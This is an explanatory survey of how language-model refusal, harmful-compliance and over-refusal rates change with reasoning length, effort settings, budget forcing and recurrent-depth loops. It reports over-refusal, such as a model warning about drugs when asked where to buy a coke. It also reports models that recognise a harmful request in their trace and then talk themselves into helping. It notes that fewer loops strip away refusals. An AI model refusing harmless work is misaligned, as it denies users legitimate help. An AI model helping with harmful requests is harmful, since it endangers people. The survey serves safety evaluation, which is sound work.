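# Measuring how the safety behaviour of language models changes with generation budget and reasoning depth

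## The question and the terms needed to measure it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning before it gives a final answer. Developers also train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Most reasoning models let whoever runs them choose roughly how much reasoning to do, and a model that reasons for longer might decline harmful requests more often, less often, or about as often. To find out which, an evaluator gives the model the same requests at several lengths of reasoning and counts the results. The main difficulty is deciding what to count and how to define "longer".

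### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a common word and otherwise part of a word. In English, a hundred tokens make about seventy-five words. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including the user's prompt, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

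An ordinary chat model begins its reply immediately after the prompt. A reasoning model first writes its reasoning, called the thinking trace, between special markers, then writes its response after the closing marker (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). It generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the response, and the finished trace becomes part of the input for the response. An ordinary chat model has to choose between refusing and helping at the end of the prompt, because the first words of its reply already commit it to one or the other. A reasoning model could make that choice at the end of the prompt, at any point along the trace, or only when the trace ends.

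The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so two runs on the same prompt should produce the same response. At ordinary settings the runs diverge, since a different token early on changes the input to every later step. A draw is one response sampled this way.

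Draws from the same prompt can differ in substance as well as wording. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models, had each model write five separate traces per prompt, and then sampled five answers from each trace. For some prompts, a model refused in some runs and gave substantial help in others. Most of that variation disappeared when the trace was held fixed, with some traces leading to refusal nearly every time and others to help. Since a single draw from such a prompt is a poor guide to what the model usually does, it is more useful to measure a probability, such as a 70% chance that a model at a given setting declines the request.

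### Three rates

To turn responses into rates, an evaluator needs a set of harmful requests, a set of harmless ones, and a judge, meaning the classifier, language model or person that labels each response. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used three labels: refusal, safe compliance (the model engages with the request and does no harm) and unsafe compliance. Labels of this kind yield three rates:

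- The **refusal rate** is the share of harmful requests that the model declines.
- The **harmful compliance rate** is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. Many papers call it the attack success rate.
- The **over-refusal rate** is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly declines.

The counts below are invented. Each model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

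| | Model A | Model B: refuses everything | Model C: helps with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: declined | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful requests: answered without harm | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests: helped | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless requests: declined | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless requests: answered | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| **Refusal rate** | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| **Harmful compliance rate** | 8% | 0% | 100% |
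| **Over-refusal rate** | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Model A's first two rates add up to 88% because it answered twelve harmful requests with something that was neither a refusal nor real help, such as general safety advice. An evaluator therefore can't work out one rate by subtracting the other from 100%.

Model B gets perfect scores for refusal and harmful compliance because it refuses everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The paper introduces a test set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, since Model C, which answers everything, would get full marks on the safe prompts alone. Some real models were close to Model B. Llama 2, with the standing instructions Meta first supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and it responded to a question about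 where to buy a can of coke by warning the user about illegal drugs.

Nor can an evaluator guess one kind of error from the other. Across the 21 downloadable models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03, which is to say none. The model Airavata-7B declined 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still helped with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both. (All of these figures come from temperature zero, so each rests on one response per prompt.)

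Some papers calculate "refusal rate" over every prompt in a test, including harmless ones, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a safer model. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biology research prompts, gives overall refusal rates from under 1% to about 95% for different models on identical prompts. Three models refused more than half of the legitimate research requests in the test.

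Developers report similar quantities under other names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests where the response did not facilitate the harm. Subtracting this from 100 gives the harmful compliance rate. Without any standing instructions, the model had a harmful compliance rate of 5.33% and an over-refusal rate of zero. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app, harmful compliance fell to 0.47% and over-refusal rose to 0.34%. That looks like a good trade-off, but a change in reasoning length could produce a similar one or a much worse one, and an evaluator who does not report over-refusal would not notice.

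### Which length

A 3,000-token response might consist of a 2,900-token reasoning trace and a short refusal, or of a 300-token trace and a long set of instructions. Only the length of the trace is relevant to whether thinking makes a model safer. The length of the answer depends largely on whether the model refuses, because refusals tend to be short and detailed help tends to be long. If an evaluator plots safety against total length, long responses will tend to look dangerous even if the model's reasoning has no effect on its choices.

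Model developers offer controls that cover different parts of the output, so "a budget of 4,000 tokens" is ambiguous unless one knows which parts it covers. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a hard cap on the trace and the answer together. Generation stops at the cap even if the response is unfinished, and a model can reach it before any of the answer appears. OpenAI therefore recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. The cap on Claude models works the same way, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Adaptive thinking*. Anthropic has also offered a thinking budget that limits only the trace, and an "effort" setting that influences all the tokens a model spends, including those in its answer.

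An allowance also differs from the realised length, which is the length the model actually uses. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* describes effort as "soft guidance", under which the model determines whether and how long to think, and may skip thinking on simple requests at the lower levels. OpenAI's models likewise use fewer tokens on easier tasks, and OpenAI's guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

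This matters for safety tests because a model may reason only briefly about a blatantly harmful request. Suppose it writes 150 tokens of reasoning and refuses, whether the allowance is 1,000 tokens or 30,000. An evaluator who sees the same refusal rate at both settings might conclude that reasoning length makes no difference, when the length never changed. Reporting the realised length next to the requested one guards against this mistake. Researchers who run the model on their own machines can also impose a length by budget forcing, which ends or prolongs the trace by inserting text into it.

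With these terms in place, the object of study is easy to state. A budget curve is a plot of one of the three rates against token budget or realised length. If $p_i(b)$ is the probability that the model declines harmful request $i$ at budget $b$, then the refusal curve over $n$ harmful requests is

$$R(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(b).$$

The harmful compliance curve has the same form, as does the over-refusal curve, which uses harmless requests instead of harmful ones. Reading one curve without the others can mislead. If a larger budget raises the refusal rate from 80% to 90% on harmful requests and from 5% to 30% on harmless ones, the model has mostly become more reluctant to answer, and not obviously better at telling the two apart.

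The results also depend on whether the horizontal axis shows the generation budget or the realised length. Every request contributes to every point on a budget curve because the evaluator sets the budget. But the model determines the realised length, so requests with long outputs may differ from those with short outputs in ways unrelated to length.

### Two opposed expectations

Reasoning may make a model safer by giving it room to notice harm and apply its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reasoning allows the company's models to follow its specific policies, and so to resist attempts to get around them. The case is most persuasive where the harm is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scatters the pieces of a harmful objective through a long text, so that the model has to put the objective together and also recognise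 it as harmful. The paper suggests that these two tasks may compete for a limited reasoning budget. If so, a model on a tight budget might work out what the user wants but have no budget left to consider whether to provide it. *RAPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for safer reasoning, similarly argues that a model needs more safety reasoning to uncover the hidden risk in a more complex prompt. These arguments give little reason to expect an improvement on blunt requests, where the harm isn't hidden.

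On the pessimistic view, more reasoning gives a model more chances to go wrong. Part of the argument is arithmetic. If every 100 tokens of reasoning had an independent 1% chance of containing a harmful passage, a trace of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a trace of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. These figures are not estimates, because the parts of a trace are far from independent. Once a trace reaches a decision to refuse, for example, the rest tends to stick to it. The figures also matter only if harmful text in the trace counts as a failure or ends up in the answer.

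The other part of the argument is that a model's own reasoning can lead it towards helping with an unsafe request. Each sentence of a trace influences the next, so once the model has begun to treat a request as an interesting technical problem, or has imagined an innocent reason for it, helping becomes the more natural continuation. A longer trace gives this more chances to happen. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that the expansion of reasoning may itself lead to unsafe responses.

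The two expectations differ over what the model does with the extra tokens, which plausibly depends on its training. Of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained to recall safety policies and reason over them in its trace. Two others learned to reason by imitating the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and their documentation mentions no safety training at that stage. The two kinds of model would probably use another thousand tokens differently.

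The extra tokens may also have no effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) calls the hopeful view a natural belief but gives a reason to doubt it. Earlier research found that in models without a trace, the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. If the same is true of reasoning models, the budget curve should be close to flat.

Both expectations could be right about the same model. If a larger budget leads it to recognise and refuse ten disguised requests it used to help with, but also to reason its way into helping with ten others it used to refuse, the refusal rate will stay the same even though twenty outcomes have changed. The net change in the refusal rate would then depend on which requests the evaluator chose. Published results point in both directions.

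### Why one setting is not enough

Developers run their main safety tests before release, but other people choose the reasoning length afterwards. OpenAI's guide lists seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", though individual models accept only some. It suggests low effort for customer support and chat assistants, and high effort for long research and agentic coding. The default varies by model. On Claude, even a sentence in the user's message can encourage or discourage thinking. The same model may therefore answer at low effort in one product and reason at length in another.

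A test at one setting measures only one point on the budget curve. If a model's harmful compliance rate is 2% at high effort, its rate at low effort could be 8% or 0.5%, and only a test at low effort can show which. Where users can turn thinking on or off, Anthropic combines the results for both modes in its safety figures. This standardises reporting across models but would hide any difference between the modes. An average across settings is a particularly poor guide to misuse, because a person with bad intentions can pick whichever setting refuses least. Testing the lowest, default and highest settings that users can select would catch a steady rise or fall, but finding a bump between those points would require testing more settings.

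## Ways to make a model reason for longer or shorter

To measure several points on a budget curve, an evaluator needs a control that changes only the length of the trace, but no available control quite does this. Evaluators mostly use four controls: a switch that turns thinking off, an effort setting, a request in the prompt, and budget forcing. Each can change something besides the length, and prompt requests often fail to change the length by the intended amount.

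### Turning thinking off

The simplest method is to turn thinking on or off. To turn it off, the software can insert an empty reasoning trace, with an opening marker followed immediately by a closing marker, so that the model goes straight to its answer. This doesn't change the weights or the user's request, and anyone who runs an open model can do it, even if the developer doesn't offer a switch.

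Turning reasoning on or off can also change other things, depending on how the developer trained the model. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models to work in both modes, so a difference between the modes may partly reflect what the models learned for each one. A model without such training has rarely or never seen an empty reasoning trace, and may behave oddly for that reason alone. In a consumer product, a different model may even answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a deeper reasoning model, partly from what the user writes. A tester who adds "think hard about this" to a prompt to lengthen the reasoning might therefore be comparing two different models.

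In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes within the same model. They gave three sizes of Qwen3 the same 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that use various tactics to get around safeguards. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Difference (points) |
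|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

Thinking made all three models less safe. The largest model gave fewer harmful answers than the smallest with thinking off, but just as many with thinking on. If each prompt received one response per mode, the standard error of each difference is about 1.5 points, so the result for the 14B model is the least certain of the three. Measuring differences of this size also requires running both modes on the same software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the program that ran the model moved the harmful compliance rate by 8.9 points.

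The traces suggest a reason for the increase. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model labelled the request harmful early in its trace and later overrode that judgement, most often on the grounds that adding a warning would be enough. In other cases it attributed the request to an innocent purpose, such as a student's curiosity. This fits the pessimistic expectation that reasoning gives a model chances to produce justifications for helping. But an on/off comparison can't show whether a trace of 4,000 tokens is more dangerous than one of 400. And since all the prompts were harmful, it can't show whether the models also declined more harmless requests with thinking off.

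### Effort settings

Many developers offer named levels of effort instead of a number of tokens. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists low, medium and high for the company's open models. The level is part of the input, and the model has learned in training to associate it with shorter or longer reasoning. Unlike an empty trace, a named level is therefore a kind of input the model has seen before. It is also the control that ordinary users have.

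Names such as "low" and "medium" rank the levels but don't show how far apart they are. Going from low to medium might add 200 tokens on one prompt and 5,000 on another. To plot the levels on a horizontal axis, an evaluator needs the actual reasoning lengths, which are not always available. Verma left OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b out of a comparison of reasoning lengths because the test software could not count its reasoning tokens directly.

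An effort level can also change more than the reasoning trace. Anthropic's setting also affects the length of the answer, and some of the longest-thinking modes change the whole procedure. The mode tested in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) combines extended reasoning with multi-agent orchestration, in which several agents work on a request together. Meta found that this mode stayed within the same risk thresholds as the ordinary model and continued to refuse well on hazardous chemistry and biology. This result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning length, because using several agents might have offset harm from the longer reasoning, or the reverse.

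A second difficulty is that violation rates can be so close to zero that a test has almost no room to show an improvement, and a harmful effect would have to be fairly large to stand out. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives refusal results for two configurations labelled SA and MA. Both had a violation rate of 0.00 on plain harmful requests, and the rates were 0.01 and 0.02 when users tried to get around the safeguards.

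Refusal rates for one model at each of its effort levels would be much more informative, but they are hard to find in 2026 system cards. Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor in the same mode. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* compares that model with GPT-5.3 Instant on handling disallowed content. Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and also compared results with and without safety instructions in the system prompt. These comparisons help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but to measure a budget curve, an evaluator has to test the same model in different modes.

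Testing only the lowest and highest effort levels would not be enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small vending business, at high rather than maximum effort. Vending-Bench tests capability, not refusal, but the result shows that performance can peak between the two ends of the effort scale.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

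An evaluator can also ask the model to think for a certain number of tokens. This can be tried with any model and needs no access to its internals, but models mostly don't keep to the requested length.

Verma asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens while they solved school-level maths problems, and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Model | Tokens requested | Thinking tokens used (mean) | Error |
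|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% |

Both models tended towards a length that suited the problem, and accuracy barely changed. Qwen3-8B exceeded the tightest requested limit on 82.5% of problems. It used less than the loosest limit on most problems, which is compliant but unhelpful for anyone who wants longer traces.

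From the first request to the last, the requested length grew by a factor of four, or two doublings, but Qwen3-8B's realised length grew by a factor of only 1.7, or about three-quarters of a doubling. If a refusal rate rose by six points over this range, a budget curve would show a rise of three points per doubling of requested length, but nearly eight per doubling of average realised length. An evaluator who reported only the requested lengths would understate the effect by more than half, and readers could not correct the error. The problem could be worse on blunt harmful requests, because a model that refuses after a short trace would probably use little of a larger allowance.

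Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found a weakness like Qwen3's in a reasoning model of their own. When they stated an upper limit in tokens, the model stayed within it in two of five runs, and they concluded that it could not reliably count tokens even after being trained to do so. When they instead limited the number of reasoning steps, with about 100 tokens to a step, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total length changed little. A vague instruction to think for a long time did increase the length, though they tested this with only two settings.

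Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, began the model's reasoning trace with a sentence stating a token budget. Without the sentence, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 27,300 tokens on competition maths problems. With it, the model averaged 23,400 whether the stated budget was 16,000 or 4,000 tokens. A version of the model trained with the 4,000-token sentence did respond to it, averaging 2,500 tokens instead of 5,600, but its accuracy fell from 52.2% to 38.3%.

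Another drawback of length requests in safety tests is that they add words to the prompt. Phrases like "answer quickly" and "consider this carefully" could affect whether a model refuses, regardless of how long it reasons. Keeping the sentence the same and changing only the number reduces this problem, but the model may still not reason for the requested length.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing as a simple way to control how long a model thinks, and compared it with requests in the prompt. If the reasoning trace reaches a maximum length, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, sometimes with a cue such as "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has so far. If the model ends its reasoning too early, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

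"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested budget forcing on s1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. It compared ways of controlling thinking length by the share of test runs that stayed within the set limits. Budget forcing scored 100%, against 40% for requests in tokens and 60% for requests in steps. The limit was usually only a maximum, so a score of 100% means that the model never exceeded it. Traces can still end before the maximum, so evaluations need to report the actual thinking length, ideally with the share of traces that were cut off at each budget.

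Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The improvement levelled off by the sixth extension, and removing the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

The inserted word also matters. Removing the marker twice and adding nothing lowered the score on a larger set of 500 maths problems from 93.0% to 90.2%, while adding "Wait" kept it at 93.0%. The word could matter more in a safety test than in maths, because "Wait" encourages the model to doubt what it has just concluded. It might lead the model to reconsider a refusal, or to notice a reason not to help after it had decided to. An evaluator who forces longer traces is therefore measuring the combined effect of extra reasoning and a nudge to reconsider. Trying other words, or none, would give some idea of how much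 the nudge contributes.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two halves of budget forcing, shortening and lengthening, separately and found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from shortening. Wu set each model's highest limit at a length it rarely exceeded, then lowered the limit in steps. Accuracy on the AIME fell in all four models tested this way, including two with no training on long reasoning traces. Problems differ in how much working they need, so each cut forces premature answers on a few more of them. The resulting plot looks like a model improving as it reasons for longer, but it could equally be described as a model getting worse as it is interrupted earlier.

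The other half of the method, appending "Wait" to prolong reasoning, had much less effect. s1's score was fairly steady until the fourth "Wait" and then went up and down, because the model kept changing its answer to one problem. In another example from the paper, a model wrongly concludes that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to the wrong answer after the next. But across the four models that Wu ran repeatedly, the first "Wait" left the answer unchanged between 70% and 99% of the time, and adding "Wait" twice raised accuracy by at most 3.3 points. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word in 87% of cases.

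Wu studied mathematics problems, where answers are right or wrong and a longer calculation is often necessary. Refusals may behave differently, since the first few sentences of reasoning might determine whether a model refuses. Still, the finding changes how to read a refusal curve made by budget forcing. Points to the left of the model's natural length come from reasoning that was cut off, while points to the right come from reasoning that was forced to continue, much of which may be repetition. Neither quite matches what happens when a model reasons for longer without being forced to. An evaluator should therefore mark on the plot where the model stops by itself.

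Forcing a model to stop reasoning can also fail. In Wu's tests, adding a hint at the end of the cut-off text was not enough, so Wu replaced the system prompt with an instruction to answer directly. This worked for most models, but a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept reasoning, and Wu had to exclude it. Changing the system prompt makes the interrupted responses harder to compare with the uninterrupted ones, which were generated under a different prompt. A safety evaluator would also need to check that the text after the marker is an answer and decide how to score responses that never finish.

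Muennighoff and colleagues tried one more way of obtaining a given length, which was to draw responses repeatedly and keep only those that were short enough. At the strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy then fell as they loosened the limit, the opposite of what budget forcing produced on the same model and test. Their suggested explanation is that short traces tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. The method selects among responses without altering any of them, so it cannot show what extra length does to a given response. (Prefix resampling, which restarts the model from a point inside an existing trace, is better suited to that.)

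### Limits that a model learns in training

All these controls depend on the model being able to use extra room to reason. Zavidnyi and colleagues showed that ordinary training can remove this ability, an effect they call budget internalization.

Developers often train reasoning models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. To save money, they cut each attempt off at a fixed length. An attempt that hits the limit without an answer gets no reward, however promising it was. This happens often on hard problems, so the model learns to finish early. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-4B on AIME problems, before and after training with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

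| Tokens allowed in the test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

At the training limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained model is far ahead, largely because the original seldom finishes within that limit. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the trained model stops improving and the original overtakes it. Tests at 8,000 and 64,000 tokens would therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. With 64,000 tokens available, the original used about 27,300 on average, while models trained under the 8,000-token limit used 6,200. The same crossover occurred in all 18 of the main training runs, which covered three families of small models.

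Zavidnyi and colleagues tried to make a model trained under a 4,000-token limit reason for longer by removing its answer and adding "Wait" up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem but was no more accurate at the largest budget, so the training had done more than teach it to stop early.

Further experiments suggest that the cut-off attempts caused this. Training on easier problems, where attempts more often finished within the limit, preserved most of the model's ability to benefit from a larger budget. So did forcing cut-off attempts to give an answer and letting that answer earn credit, but this also removed the gain at small budgets. The effect also appeared without reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate artificially shortened traces lowered its accuracy at 64,000 tokens by 38 points, while imitating naturally short traces caused no such drop.

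None of these experiments measured refusals, and the models had only about four to five billion active parameters. But the shortening carried over from maths to science questions and programming, so it may well carry over to harmful requests. If it does, a refusal curve could go flat at 8,000 tokens only because the model's traces stop growing there. Researchers could detect this by checking the actual trace lengths. If a model writes more tokens only when forced to, a flat curve is still ambiguous, because the extra tokens may contain little new reasoning.

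### Why two settings are not enough

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning lengths and found a more complicated pattern than the one the Qwen3 comparison might suggest, in which reasoning is bad for safety and more of it is worse. It used six models that DeepSeek had made by training open Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The first setting gave the model an empty trace. The second gave it a ready-made trace of one sentence, saying in effect that it could answer without thinking much. The third was the default, in which the model ended the trace itself. In the fourth, the software removed the end-of-thinking marker, with the option of inserting a word such as "Wait" in its place, until it had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

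The table shows the percentage of safe responses at temperature zero. StrongReject here has 310 requests that violate usage policies, and the WildJailbreak sample has 250 prompts designed to get around safeguards.

| Model | StrongReject: none | Less | Default | More | WildJailbreak: none | Less | Default | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 95.2 | 71.2 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 48.8 | 61.2 |
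| R1-7B | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| R1-8B | 99.7 | 98.1 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| R1-14B | 99.7 | 99.4 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| R1-70B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

In every row, on both sets of prompts, the default is the least safe of the four settings. Safety falls as the model begins to reason and partly recovers when the software makes it reason for longer. An evaluator who tested R1-70B on StrongReject with only no thinking and the default would have reported that reasoning lowers safety by 44 points, while one who tested only the default and more thinking would have reported that reasoning raises it by 32. Both reports would be accurate, but each would suggest the wrong prediction for the setting it left out. An evaluator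 needs at least three settings to detect a dip like this, and one of them must fall inside it.

The two sides of the dip are not equally well supported. The fall from no thinking to the default is very large on StrongReject, partly because Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, and an empty trace cannot contain anything harmful. Across the R1 models, 22.4% of default responses to StrongReject had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. Counting answers alone would raise the default's overall score from about 41% to about 64%, still far below the scores with an empty trace. The Qwen3 comparison, in which the judge looked for harmful answers, also shows a fall.

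The recovery with longer thinking is less certain. Scoring doesn't explain it, because a longer trace gives the judge more text to find harm in. On StrongReject the gains range from 6 to 32 points, but on WildJailbreak they are mostly small, and R1-32B's gain of 1.6 points amounts to four prompts. In a smaller test of 50 WildJailbreak prompts with five draws each, R1-14B was safe on all five draws for 42% of prompts by default and 40% with more thinking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long trace lets the model reflect on its earlier reasoning and correct it. The repeated "Wait" could produce the same result by prompting the model to reconsider, regardless of the trace's length.

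The four settings differ in the type of intervention as well as in length. The one-sentence trace made every model safer than the default, even though its wording, that the model can simply answer, might be expected to encourage compliance. Both sets of prompts are also entirely harmful, so a model with a near-perfect score on an empty trace might also refuse many harmless requests. A cleaner test would include harmless prompts and force the trace to end at, say, 0, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, using the same inserted text each time. That would measure how safety falls as the trace gets longer, using a single control. It could not measure how safety recovers at greater lengths, because the evaluator has to add something to keep the model going past the point where it stops by itself.

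## Depth that a count of visible tokens misses

Budget forcing and other controls on visible reasoning change how much text a model writes before it answers. But a model can also do more work on each token, or revise the same text more times, without making the trace longer. Researchers use "depth" for both, and for how far into a conversation a reply comes. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of depth to vary and keep the others fixed.

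### Running the same layers again

An ordinary model chooses each token by passing its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it writes a token. A thinking trace gets around this limit. As Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, so it can do more steps in sequence than a single pass allows.

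A recurrent-depth model, also known as a looped transformer, gets more steps out of the same layers by running them several times before it picks a token. Each run is a loop. If $h_k$ is the model's internal state after $k$ loops and $x$ is the input, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x),$$

where $f$ is the repeated block of layers. The state after the last loop determines the probabilities for the next token. Because $f$ uses the same weights every time, whoever runs the model can in principle change the number of loops without retraining it.

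The machine-learning researcher Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs each token through a stack of 22 layers twice. It does the work of 44 layers on each token but needs storage for only 22. A 1,000-token trace therefore takes 44,000 layer passes instead of 22,000, but the token count is 1,000 either way.

### Fewer loops, fewer refusals

The most direct evidence on loops and refusals comes from Ouro, a family of small open models whose developers trained them with four loops. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, ran them with one, two, three and four loops on 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, at temperature zero. Their main measure is the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does a model that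 refuses nothing. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning:

| Loops | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance rate | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.062 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.785 | 0.054 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |

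Reducing the number of loops from four to two lowered the refusal gap from 0.827 to 0.644 and raised harmful compliance from 0.038 to 0.205. The rise in harmful compliance is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 0.775 to 0.692. That is ten fewer correct answers out of 120, which could partly be chance.

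Azizi and colleagues emphasise that the model kept 89% of its accuracy while harmful compliance rose 5.3-fold. This contrast is somewhat unfair, because even a small increase in a rate near zero can multiply it several times. Measured the same way as accuracy, the model kept 78% of its refusal gap. At one loop, it kept 40% of its accuracy and 16% of its refusal gap. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for this model but not for two other Ouro models, so the claim that refusal degrades before arithmetic is well supported for only one of the three. The loss at half depth also varies by model. On the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, harmful compliance rose only from 0.035 to 0.054 at two loops, but reached 0.344 at one.

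At low loop counts, a model may produce repetitive text that neither refuses nor helps, and a judge can mistake this for harmful compliance. Azizi and colleagues therefore filtered out any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences had already appeared, or in which more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. At two loops, 99.2% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful prompts passed, so the filter barely affects the headline result. At one loop, only 98 of 260 passed, and the 0.622 in the table covers only those 98.

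The number of loops can also change the length of an answer. To rule out length as an explanation, Azizi and colleagues ran an equal-length protocol, which cuts each answer to the shortest length that the same prompt produced at any loop count. They warn against comparing these results cell by cell with the others. The judge sees less of each answer under this protocol, so the same model at the same loop count could get a different rate. Ouro-2.6B, whose rates come only from the equal-length runs, had a refusal gap of 0.685 at three loops and 0.303 at one. These two figures can be compared with each other, but not with the 0.785 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking in the table. The trend is the same across protocols. Before filtering, the refusal gaps from three ways of generating answers were within 0.035 of each other at two or more loops.

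Another check generated no text at all. Azizi and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to a sentence that begins to help with the probability it gave to a refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking favoured helping on 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and 77.0% at one, while the figure for harmless prompts barely moved. (Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect on this test.)

### What the missing loops do

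The models' internal states seem to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones well before the models can act on the difference. A simple classifier reading Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's internal state separated the two almost as well after one loop (0.967) as after four (0.986), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but it makes a failure to detect harm an unlikely explanation for the lost refusals. The models also run almost no extra loops on harmful prompts, where they might help. Ouro has a built-in rule for stopping early, but across all models and thresholds, the average stopping points for harmful and harmless prompts never differed by more than 0.058 of a loop.

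With less computation, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lost more of its refusal gap than of its accuracy, but reducing computation doesn't always have this effect. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its accuracy.

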